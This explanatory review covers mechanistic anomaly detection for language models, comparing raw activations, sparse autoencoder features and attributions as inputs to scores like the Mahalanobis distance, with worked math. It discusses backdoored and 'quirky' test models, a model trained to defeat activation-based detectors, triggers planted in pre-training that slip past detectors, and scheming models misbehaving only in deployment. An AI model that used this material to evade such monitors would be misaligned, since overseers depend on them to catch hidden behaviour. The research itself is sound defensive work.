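# Choosing what to score for anomalies inside a language model: raw activations, sparse autoencoder features or attributions

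## How an anomaly score is built from a model's internals

Mechanistic anomaly detection means noticing when a neural network reaches an output by an unusual internal process, whether or not the output looks wrong. A detector compares the network's internals on a new input with those on inputs where the network is known or believed to work normally, and reduces the comparison to one number, the anomaly score.

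A language model computes too many internal numbers to compare usefully, so anyone building an anomaly score has to choose which to include and in what form. Researchers have tried raw activations (the network's intermediate values), the entries of a learned dictionary called a sparse autoencoder, estimates of how much each internal part affects the output, and measures of how the output depends on the trained parameters. They disagree about which is best, and most of the direct evidence comes from a few studies of small models with planted behaviour.

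### Right output, wrong reason

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the problem in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has computed internally but does not output. In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts extremely well what they will record over the next hour. The owner would like to use the predictions to tell whether the diamond is safe. But the output isn't enough to tell, because the model predicts the same picture if the diamond stays where it is and if a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames of video or tampers with the cameras.

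Christiano's idea was to check the reason for the prediction instead. On examples without tampering, the normal reason the picture stays stable is that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. When a new input also leads to a stable picture, we check whether the normal reason still explains it. Let $f$ be the model together with some property of its output, $D$ a set of inputs on which all is well, and $x^*$ a new input. We want to know how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ is due to the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much is due to something new.

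This is a different question from whether $x^*$ is a strange input. As ARC point out, a model can process an innocuous input anomalously or a bizarre one normally. Detecting only strange inputs is an easier problem, and it is hard to tell from a benchmark score which problem a detector has solved.

There is also no agreed definition of "reason" or "mechanism". ARC set out to formalise explanations of model behaviour. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* argues for experimental work on harder benchmarks and better detectors alongside ARC's effort, but acknowledges that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. In the experiments, researchers use statistics instead of explanations. They take a vector of numbers from the model's processing and check whether it lies far from the vectors that normal inputs produce.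 This approach relies on the hypothesis, stated in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), that an unusual mechanism will show up as a statistical outlier.

Unusual behaviour can also be harmless. Suppose the normal examples in the vault contain no attempted robberies. If an AI system then foils a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that doesn't appear in those examples, and Christiano's method may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Someone still has to investigate a high score to find out whether anything is wrong.

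### What the designer chooses

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream, which is a few thousand numbers long in models with seven or eight billion parameters. The model is a stack of layers, each of which reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores, called logits, one for each token that could come next.

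A model's parameters are the weights fixed by training, and its activations are the values it computes for each input. A gradient with respect to an activation or a parameter measures how fast a chosen output changes when that number changes slightly.

The designer of a detector picks a representation, which is a vector that describes how the model processed one input. It might be the residual stream at layer 16, or a list of estimated effects with one entry per attention head. The designer also picks a scoring rule, the formula that turns this vector into a single number, and a trusted set, the inputs that define what is normal.

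An effect of the scoring rule can easily be mistaken for an effect of the representation. Johnston and colleagues separated the two where they could by running the same scoring rules on activations and on estimated effects. But one of their rules counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on a test input and were never active on trusted inputs. This count makes sense for features that are mostly zero, but it is meaningless for raw activations, which are almost never zero. Comparing that detector with a distance-based detector on activations therefore changes both the representation and the scoring rule.

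*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a defender who receives a trained model, knows nothing about how it was trained, and has a small trusted set of inputs on which it is known to behave normally. The paper notes that the defender has to trust the mechanisms behind the outputs as well as the outputs themselves, since a model can produce a correct answer through an abnormal mechanism. It also reports that its detector got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger it was supposed to catch. A trusted set can also be clean but too narrow, in which case everything outside its range looks anomalous.

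### Distance and density

The most common scoring rule is the Mahalanobis distance. The designer runs the model on the trusted set, collects the representations and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The score of a new representation $x$ is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

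The inverse covariance rescales space so that a step counts for more in directions where trusted data hardly vary. Take two coordinates with mean zero, variance 1 each and correlation 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the point $(1, 1)$ the squared distance is $(1 - 1.8 + 1)/0.19 \approx 1.05$, so $d \approx 1.03$. For $(1, -1)$ it is $(1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20$, so $d \approx 4.47$. Neither point has a coordinate that is unusual on its own, but $(1, -1)$ is an unusual combination because the two coordinates nearly always rise and fall together on trusted data. A rule that treated the coordinates as independent would miss this, because it would give both points the same score of 1.41, their ordinary distance from the mean.

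With thousands of coordinates, $\Sigma$ has millions of entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than coordinates. Practical detectors therefore need a workaround. Johnston and colleagues tried a variant that measures distance only along the directions of greatest variance in the trusted data (the top principal components), and for sparse autoencoder features they tried one that ignores correlations. As the example shows, ignoring correlations can discard what made an input anomalous.

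The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that trusted data form a single cluster around their mean. If a representation takes values near −1 on one kind of trusted input and near +1 on another, and the mean is 0, a new input at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though no trusted input is close to it.

The local outlier factor (LOF) handles this case better. It finds the trusted points nearest to the new one and uses their distances to estimate the density around it. It then estimates the density around each of those neighbours in the same way and divides their average by the new point's density. A ratio near 1 means the new point is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours, while a ratio well above 1 means it sits in emptier space, as the input at 0 would. Because the comparison is local, a gap that would give a high score next to a tight cluster can give an ordinary one next to a loose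 cluster. However, the score depends on which points count as near, and in thousands of dimensions a lot of irrelevant variation can affect that.

### Reading the results

The studies mostly report a detector's performance as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If three anomalous cases score 5, 4 and 2 and three normal cases score 3, 1 and 1, the anomalous case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

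AUROC is convenient because it can be computed without choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, the threshold that would flag 5% of trusted inputs. In a stream of 100,000 inputs with 10 anomalies, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies at that threshold would flag nine of them, along with about 5,000 normal inputs. Such a detector could still have an AUROC well above 0.9, depending on how its scores are distributed. A high AUROC on a test set with many anomalies is therefore little help in predicting how much work the alarms would create when anomalies are rare.

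Scores also depend on the data available to the detector. An online detector scores each case as it arrives, using only the trusted set. An offline detector also has the whole batch of test cases, but no labels marking the anomalous ones. Johnston and colleagues liken the online setting to a high-stakes problem, where the aim is to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens, and the offline setting to one where people can tolerate some failures and improve the detector as examples accumulate.

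Offline detection has an advantage when anomalies resemble one another. One rule that uses this, which Johnston and colleagues call quantum entropy, first rescales the test data with the trusted covariance, so that normal data should have variance 1 in every direction. Directions with more variance than that are suspect. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, if a tenth of the test batch clusters around $(1, -1)$ with the same spread as the normal cases, the rescaled batch has variance $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 20 = 2.8$ along that direction, and the rule can give it extra weight. A single such case would barely change the variance of a large batch.

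EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky-model experiments, noted in an earlier blog report that offline methods might lose this advantage if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples, because each anomaly would then be new. Its own test has only one kind of anomaly, which plausibly inflates offline methods' scores. Offline and online scores are therefore not comparable as evidence about representations.

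### Why researchers plant the anomalies

Computing an AUROC requires knowing which test cases are truly anomalous, and nobody knows this for naturally occurring behaviour in a large model. Researchers therefore train a model to have two mechanisms and a known cue that switches between them.

In December 2023, EleutherAI published the first quirky models, which are language models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to answer yes-or-no questions differently depending on whose name is in the prompt. The model learns to answer as accurately as it can when the name is Alice, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when the name is Bob. A prompt might ask whether the named character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Other datasets cover arithmetic, science questions, the sentiment of a text and which hemisphere a city lies in. When Bob's rule happens to give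 the right answer, the model's output is the same under both names, but the model reaches it differently. Johnston and colleagues report separate scores for the cases where Alice and Bob agree, which are the closest to Christiano's diamond example.

In the original design, every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well just by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. Their trusted set uses only the first four Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter of the dataset. The test set uses the last twelve names of each kind and questions from the hardest quarter. Normal and anomalous test cases now both have unfamiliar names, so an unfamiliar name alone doesn't indicate an anomaly. The detector also has to handle normal questions that are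 harder than any in the trusted set, which is roughly the position of a supervisor who can only vouch for a model's answers on easy problems.

This only partly closes the loophole. To behave as trained, the model must still distinguish Bob-like names internally, and a detector might detect that distinction rather than the faulty rule that follows. The shift from easy to hard questions also caused problems in two datasets. In the science dataset, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for easy questions and over 99% were "false" for hard ones, and the population dataset had a similar flip. On these datasets, a detector that treats "false" answers as novel will flag normal test cases as anomalous. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this, but kept both datasets as a test of extreme shift.

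Backdoored models are the other common test bed. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Keenan and colleagues use image classifiers that respond to small patterns added to a picture, and language models that answer helpfully until the trigger appears and then print a hostile sentence. The trigger is a fixed tag in one language model and, in another, a biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. They trained a third with a penalty for differences between triggered and clean activations, to defeat detectors that rely on activations. Anyone reading the anomalous output of most of these language models would notice something was wrong, so they are a weaker test of the diamond problem than the quirky questions on which both rules agree.

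Christiano recommended backdoors as a test bed because they involve two clearly different mechanisms, make it easy to tell whether a method works, and can be built even in tiny models. Researchers can also make the test deliberately hard by having the defender commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. He distinguished this from finding out whether a model contains a backdoor when nobody has seen the trigger, which he expected to be much harder.

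Jenner took seriously the possibility that every benchmark with known answers is a poor proxy for realistic cases, in which nobody planted the behaviour, and that it may be hard to find out whether this is so. One difference, he notes, is that training explicitly teaches a backdoored model its bad behaviour, whereas the main worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave in deployment without having done so in training. Johnston and colleagues call their own manipulations quite artificial.

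*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises a more specific doubt, based on models whose developers inserted harmless triggers during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns language. If backdoors planted that early run through the model's normal machinery instead of building their own, detectors that look for out-of-distribution activations can miss them. The language models of Keenan and colleagues and of Johnston and colleagues acquired their planted behaviour in fine-tuning, after pre-training, so good scores on them may not carry over to backdoors planted during pre-training.

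Christiano also suggested using distinctions that models already have instead of planting them. For example, a model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may output "yes" because it represents the first as true or because it represents the second as true. The output is the same either way. Researchers can be much less sure which reason applies in a given case than they could with a planted distinction.

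### State, effect and parameter dependence

The candidate representations differ in what they record about the model. Raw activations record its internal state, the values it computed on this input. Sparse autoencoder features record the same state in terms of features the autoencoder has learned. Attributions record how much the output would change if part of that state had been different. The method of Keenan and colleagues records how the output depends on the model's parameters. It perturbs the weights slightly, many times over, and checks whether the loss on the new input (a measure of how poorly the perturbed model predicts the original output) moves together with the losses on trusted inputs.

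A toy model shows how these come apart. Let a sound route compute a value $a$ using a parameter $p$, let a shortcut compute a value $b$ using a parameter $q$, and let a switch $s$ decide between them:

$$y = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

On trusted inputs, $s = 1$. The output is 3 both for a trusted input with $a = b = 3$ and for a new input with the same $a$ and $b$ but $s = 0$.

The state $(s, a, b)$ goes from $(1, 3, 3)$ to $(0, 3, 3)$, a change in one coordinate that is easy to spot here. In a real model, nobody has labelled the switch, and flipping it may slightly shift thousands of coordinates that constantly vary for harmless reasons.

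We can measure the effects of $a$ and $b$ by replacing each in turn with its average over the trusted set, which we assume is 0 for both. On the trusted input, replacing $a$ lowers the output by 3, and replacing $b$ leaves it unchanged. On the new input, these effects are reversed, so the vector of effects changes from $(3, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$. The inputs also differ in which parameter affects their output. A small change to $p$ changes the output on trusted inputs but not on the new one, while a small change to $q$ changes only the output on the new input.

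The toy example favours effects and parameters because it has a clean switch and two separate routes. If the shortcut ran through the same parameters as the sound route, small changes to them would change every output, and the contrast would shrink or disappear. The alternatives to activations also need more compute. The forward pass that produces the output already computes the activations, while attributions also need gradients, and the method of Keenan and colleagues needs many forward passes and gradient computations.

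With the model's weights fixed, the input determines the activations, and the activations determine every effect. A complete record of the activations therefore already contains all the information in sparse autoencoder features or attributions. The dispute is over which representation lets a simple scoring rule detect a change of mechanism when only a limited set of trusted examples is available.

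If the output were a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient would be the same for every input. A gradient-based attribution for each activation would then be that activation shifted and multiplied by a constant. These changes don't affect the Mahalanobis distance, so a detector using attributions would give the same scores as one using activations, as long as no weight is zero. Attributions can help only when the gradient changes from one input to the next, as it does in the toy model, where the gradient of $y$ with respect to $a$ is $s$.

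## The case for raw activations

The simplest representation to score is the residual-stream vector at some layer. The model already computes this vector as it runs, so the detector adds very little work. Scoring a 4,096-dimensional vector with the Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million multiplications, while a model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion to process one token.

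Raw activations also need no second network. A detector that scores sparse autoencoder features needs a trained autoencoder, and an autoencoder that fits one model may fit a modified version of it badly. Johnston and colleagues, for example, applied autoencoders trained on the base model (the model before fine-tuning) to the quirky versions. A detector that scores raw activations needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, both computed from the model under test.

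The raw activations at the layer the detector reads also contain everything that later layers use. Those layers work only from the residual stream, so if they treat two inputs differently, the inputs' vectors must already differ at the detector's layer. Differences in earlier layers may not show up there, because different computations can produce the same vectors.

This guarantee covers the vectors of all the tokens together, but most detectors keep only one vector per input, often by averaging over the tokens, which can hide an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy example in which normal and anomalous sequences contain different token vectors with the same average, so no distance computed on the average can separate them. The paper replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which learns how to weight the tokens.

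In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of token made a large difference. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour left out of the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), scheming and extreme flattery. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a guard built on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's final-layer activations raised the catch rate to 44.8% when they used the last token's activations, but only to 39.3% when they averaged activations over tokens.

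### What a change of basis can't do

A linear change of coordinates doesn't change the full Mahalanobis distance, although a lot of work on representations looks for better coordinates in which to describe activations.

Let $y = Ax + b$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $b$ any fixed vector. The trusted mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the trusted covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The squared distance in the new coordinates is therefore

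$$(x-\mu)^\top A^\top \left(A\Sigma A^\top\right)^{-1} A\,(x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\, \Sigma^{-1} A^{-1} A\,(x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

The $A$s cancel, so every input keeps the same score. This holds whether the means and covariances are the true ones or estimated from data, as long as $\Sigma$ has an inverse.

Scoring inputs by how improbable they are under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data doesn't avoid this. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian with full covariance is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank inputs identically.

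New coordinates can still help a simpler scoring rule. In the earlier example, two coordinates had variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ had squared distances of 1.05 and 20. A rule that ignores correlations gave both points a squared distance of 2. The sum and the difference of the two coordinates are uncorrelated on trusted data, with variances of 3.8 and 0.2. If we use these as the new coordinates, $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$ and scores $4/3.8 \approx 1.05$, while $(1, -1)$ becomes $(0, 2)$ and scores $4/0.2 = 20$. The simple rule now gives the same scores that the full distance already gave in the original coordinates.

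Adding dimensions doesn't help by itself either. If the new dimensions are weighted sums of the old ones, the enlarged covariance matrix has no inverse. We can instead use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions where the trusted data vary, and this gives the same distance as before.

So a new representation can beat raw activations under this distance if it transforms them nonlinearly, drops dimensions that contain mostly noise, or adds information from elsewhere in the model. Otherwise, any advantage has to come from a simpler scoring rule. This argument doesn't apply to the local outlier factor if it finds neighbours by ordinary distance, since stretching an axis can change which points are nearest.

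### Too few examples for 4,096 dimensions

The proof assumes that $\Sigma$ has an inverse, but it doesn't when there are too few trusted examples. An estimate from $n$ examples can have nonzero variance in at most $n - 1$ directions. With 1,000 trusted inputs in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions appear to have no variance, and the distance formula would divide by zero along each one.

Having more examples than dimensions usually makes the covariance matrix invertible, but the inverse can still be inaccurate. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the true variance is 1 in every direction. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, implies that the variances estimated from 5,000 examples will range from about 0.01 to 3.6. The squared distance divides by these estimates, so a harmless deviation in a direction whose variance is underestimated can count about a hundred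 times as much as it should. With 50,000 examples the range narrows to roughly 0.5 to 1.7, which is tolerable, but few people have 50,000 inputs on which they would vouch for the model's reasoning.

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the covariance estimate towards a simpler matrix. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a basic version in its Mahalanobis baseline, which runs on residual-stream activations. It adds $\lambda I$ to the covariance before inverting it, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. Every direction then has a variance of at least $\lambda$, so the matrix can be inverted.

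Adding $\lambda$ to each variance makes the distance less sensitive to departures along directions where trusted data hardly vary. Suppose a new input departs from the mean by 1 along a direction with variance 0.01. This adds 100 to the squared distance, while the same departure along a direction with variance 1 adds only 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the contributions become 0.99 and 0.5, so the first departure counts about twice as much as the second instead of 100 times as much.

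Shrinkage also breaks the invariance. It adds the same $\lambda$ to the variance along every axis, and stretching an axis changes how large $\lambda$ is relative to that variance. Scores therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, although rotating the axes still doesn't change them. So a linear change of basis could make a detector that uses shrinkage better or worse for reasons unrelated to mechanisms.

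The pseudo-inverse avoids choosing a $\lambda$ but ignores every direction in which the trusted examples did not vary. Johnston and colleagues did much the same for one of their offline rules, which compares a case's likelihood under Gaussians fitted to the trusted and test data. They first projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted covariance was non-zero, because they had few examples for so many dimensions. This method gives no weight to movement along a direction in which no trusted input has moved, although such movement might be the clearest sign of something new. Directions with tiny but non-zero estimated variance still get enormous weights.

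Another option is to keep only the top principal components, where the variance is large and easier to estimate. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector that fits separate Gaussians to benign and malicious examples, does this and then applies shrinkage. In EleutherAI's experiments on quirky versions of Mistral 7B, keeping only the top components lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796. On questions about which hemisphere a city is in, it fell from 0.988 to 0.754, so the discarded directions must have held most of the information that distinguished the anomalous cases. But on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.673.

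*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most informative anomalies appear in coordinates that vary little on clean inputs. Its method takes the difference between the vectors at consecutive layers and divides each coordinate of that difference by its standard deviation on clean data. This keeps the low-variance coordinates that a top-components rule tends to discard. A small trusted set is enough, because the method needs only a mean and a standard deviation per coordinate. But it ignores correlations, so it would miss a point like $(1, -1)$ when the two coordinates normally rise and fall together.

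Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the right number of components to keep depends on what the detector is looking for. They studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they used the anomalous images to help choose the components, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, components chosen to detect one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse at detecting others. Irrelevant directions therefore make detection substantially worse, but a designer who hasn't seen the anomaly can't tell which directions are irrelevant.

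### Rescaling and normalising flows

The invariance result does not cover nonlinear transformations, the simplest of which is to divide each vector by its length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested this on 44 image classifiers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it reduced the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. The change needs no training and helped all but three of the models.

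The gain was possible because the ordinary method makes a bad assumption. It treats each class of images as a Gaussian cluster, with the same covariance for every class. Vectors from such a cluster in a thousand dimensions would all have nearly the same length, but in many of the classifiers the lengths varied widely. Longer vectors therefore tended to get higher anomaly scores, whether or not the image was unfamiliar. Plain black or single-colour images produced short vectors and often passed as normal.

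This may carry over to language models, because Llama and Mistral models rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the direction probably matters more than the length there too. But Müller and Hein tested only image models, and a language model's trusted set doesn't have a thousand labelled classes whose means the detector can use.

A normalising flow learns a more elaborate nonlinear transformation from data. It is an invertible network that maps each vector to another of the same size, so the original can be recovered exactly from the output. Training adjusts the map until its outputs follow a simple distribution chosen in advance. If activations form curved or lopsided clouds that a Gaussian describes badly, a good flow turns them into a regular cloud, where distance from the centre may better indicate which activations are unusual.

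EleutherAI had flows already trained on activations from layers 23 and 29 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and applied them to its quirky versions. The target distribution made every output coordinate an independent Laplace variable (sharply peaked, with heavier tails than a Gaussian) with mean 0 and variance 1. For an output $z$, this gives an immediate anomaly score,

$$-\log p(z) = \sqrt{2}\sum_i |z_i| + \text{constant}$$

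which needs no trusted set at all. EleutherAI compared it with the Mahalanobis distance on the same outputs, using a mean and covariance estimated from the trusted set.

In the paper by Johnston and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance reached a mean AUROC of 0.741 on raw activations and 0.737 on the flow's outputs, while the Laplace score reached 0.581. When EleutherAI compared raw and transformed activations from the same layers, the scores were also very similar on each individual dataset.

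EleutherAI thought the Laplace score failed because either the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the flow's outputs away from the distribution it was trained to produce. The score would then measure distance from a centre that no longer applied. Its AUROC varied widely by dataset, with 1.000 on squaring numbers and 0.426 on subtracting them. The Mahalanobis distance can correct for this shift because it takes its centre and scale from the trusted set.

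It is harder to explain why the flow made no difference to the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI found this somewhat surprising, since the flow should have greatly changed the distribution of activations. The flow may be close to linear over the small region where these prompts lie. If so, the scores should be nearly equal, by the invariance argument. EleutherAI didn't report a test of this.

The match in average scores is also weaker evidence than it looks. With layers combined, both detectors scored above 0.96 on all five arithmetic datasets and below 0.56 on all five others, so there was little room for a difference on the easy ones. In three of the five hard datasets, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. Llama did learn the planted behaviour in the other two, the questions about city populations and about sentiment. Raw activations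 scored 0.491 and 0.541 on these, and the flow's outputs scored 0.475 and 0.553, so the learned nonlinear transformation didn't clearly help on the two datasets where it could have.

### Unfamiliar input or unfamiliar mechanism?

The main objection to raw activations is that they reflect many properties of an input, including its topic, language, style and difficulty. An activation's distance from the trusted mean grows when any of these changes, even if the model does its task in the usual way.

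Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the trusted data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. When the Mahalanobis distance was added, it flagged 98.4% at the same threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

The repair was cheap. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance, the false alarms fell to 7.6%, and the average share of misbehaviour caught stayed at 44.8%. The algebra makes it clear why a few examples can do so much. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trusted data sits at the same offset from the mean as the harmless novelty, and let $s$ be the squared distance of that offset before these examples were added. If we ignore the small shift in the mean, the new squared distance is about

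$$\frac{s}{1 + \varepsilon s}$$

which can never exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With $s = 10{,}000$ and one trusted example in a thousand at the offset, the squared distance drops to about 900.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have verified that a novelty is benign. That seems right, but the formula applies equally to anything else at the same offset, so a harmful conversation in Swahili would also lose most of the distance that came from the language. The seven misbehaviour sets were not in Swahili, so we can't tell from the unchanged 44.8% whether the detector would still catch such a conversation.

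Even with the distance, the guard caught only 1.8% of conversations in which an assistant wrote insecure code, up from none. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training. Li and colleagues give a simple example, in which they trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Li and colleagues argue that such methods measure the wrong thing, because being far from the training data in activation space is not the same as coming from a different distribution.

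These objections apply somewhat less to mechanistic anomaly detection. The classifier's task didn't require it to distinguish dogs from cats, but a model that switches mechanism has to represent whatever makes it switch. That difference must be somewhere in its activations, though it may be small or at a layer or token that the detector doesn't read. This answers the objection about missed anomalies, but not the one about false alarms.

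Both kinds of change appeared when EleutherAI plotted the layer-16 activations of the quirky Mistral model on the city-population questions. Normal and anomalous cases separated along the first principal component. The easy trusted questions separated from the hard but normal test questions along the second, possibly because that component tracks population size. The Mahalanobis distance adds both changes into one score, but it still separated normal from anomalous cases perfectly once EleutherAI combined the layers. A detector can therefore work despite a shift in difficulty if the change of mechanism is large enough.

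The distance on raw activations did much worse on the science questions, which had flipped answers. For Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.384 at layer 25, so normal cases usually scored as more anomalous than the anomalous ones.

Defenders of raw activations can reply that every other representation has the same problem. A new topic will activate new sparse autoencoder features, will change which attention heads affect the output, and may change which parameters the answer depends on. Any method that compares a new case with trusted ones will react to some kind of novelty. Results on the science questions support this reply, since none of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues ran on Mistral scored above 0.642 on them, whatever representation they used.

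Still, some representations might be less sensitive than others to harmless novelty, relative to their sensitivity to a change of mechanism. Raw activations have no particular advantage here, because they retain all the information, including the irrelevant part, and the covariance matrix can only discount the kinds of variation found in the trusted set.

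## The case for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs come from interpretability research. Researchers in that field commonly hypothesize that a language model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that it can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because the directions overlap. If so, each coordinate of the residual stream mixes many unrelated concepts, and a good SAE would separate them.

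Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could help anomaly detection because a new mechanism might activate features that were inactive throughout the trusted set. Erik Jenner also proposed anomaly detection as a test of SAEs. It is hard to judge how interpretable an SAE's features are, but easy to check whether a simple detector improves when it scores them instead of raw activations.

### How an SAE works

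Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard design. An encoder computes the strength of each feature $i$ from the activation vector $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is active only when $x$ points far enough along $w_i$. A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the active features:

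$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ stands for and $c$ is a fixed vector. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so a feature tends to stay active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ in proportion, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

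A top-k SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features for each vector and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. EleutherAI used top-k SAEs in its experiments on quirky models.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained even on ordinary text. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

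Anomaly detection with sparse autoencoder features depends on the ReLU or top-k step. Without it, the encoder would be a linear map into a larger space, and by the earlier invariance argument, the full Mahalanobis distance would generally give the same scores as on raw activations.

### Three ways to score features

EleutherAI tried two scores. One is the count of newly active features, those that no trusted input activated. The other is the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, the version without correlations. If feature $i$ has mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$ on trusted data, the squared distance is

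$$\sum_i \frac{(f_i(x) - m_i)^2}{v_i}$$

Ignoring correlations between features is mostly a practical choice, because the covariance matrix for even a fairly small dictionary of 32,768 features has over 500 million distinct entries.

A third option is to use the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ as the anomaly score. It measures how much of the activation vector the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, so it doesn't depend on which features were active on trusted inputs.

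A two-dimensional example shows how the scores differ. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of trusted input, with activations $(2, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. A new input has activations $(1, 1)$, and both coordinates are well within the trusted range. Their combination doesn't produce an unusually large full Mahalanobis distance either. The trusted mean is $(0, 0)$, each coordinate has variance 2 and the correlation is zero, so the new point has a squared distance of 1, while every trusted point has a squared distance of 2.

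Suppose a top-k SAE has $k = 1$ and five features. Four have directions of length 1 along the positive and negative axes, and the fifth has the diagonal direction $(0.71, 0.71)$. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and keeps only the feature with the largest result. It keeps the feature along the positive first axis for $(2, 0)$, with strength 2, and the diagonal feature for $(1, 1)$, with strength 1.41. No trusted input activates the diagonal feature, so the count of newly active features is 1 for the new input and 0 for every trusted one.

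The diagonal Mahalanobis distance would divide by zero here, because the diagonal feature has zero variance on trusted data. If the designer sets a minimum variance of 0.01, the new point gets a squared distance of about 201, while trusted points get 4. With a minimum of 0.1, the new point gets about 21. If the designer drops every feature that didn't vary on trusted data, the new point gets 1.33 and looks more normal than any trusted point. So how well this score detects a new feature depends heavily on an arbitrary choice about how to treat features that didn't vary on trusted data.

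The reconstruction error is zero for all five points, because the dictionary has an entry for each of them.

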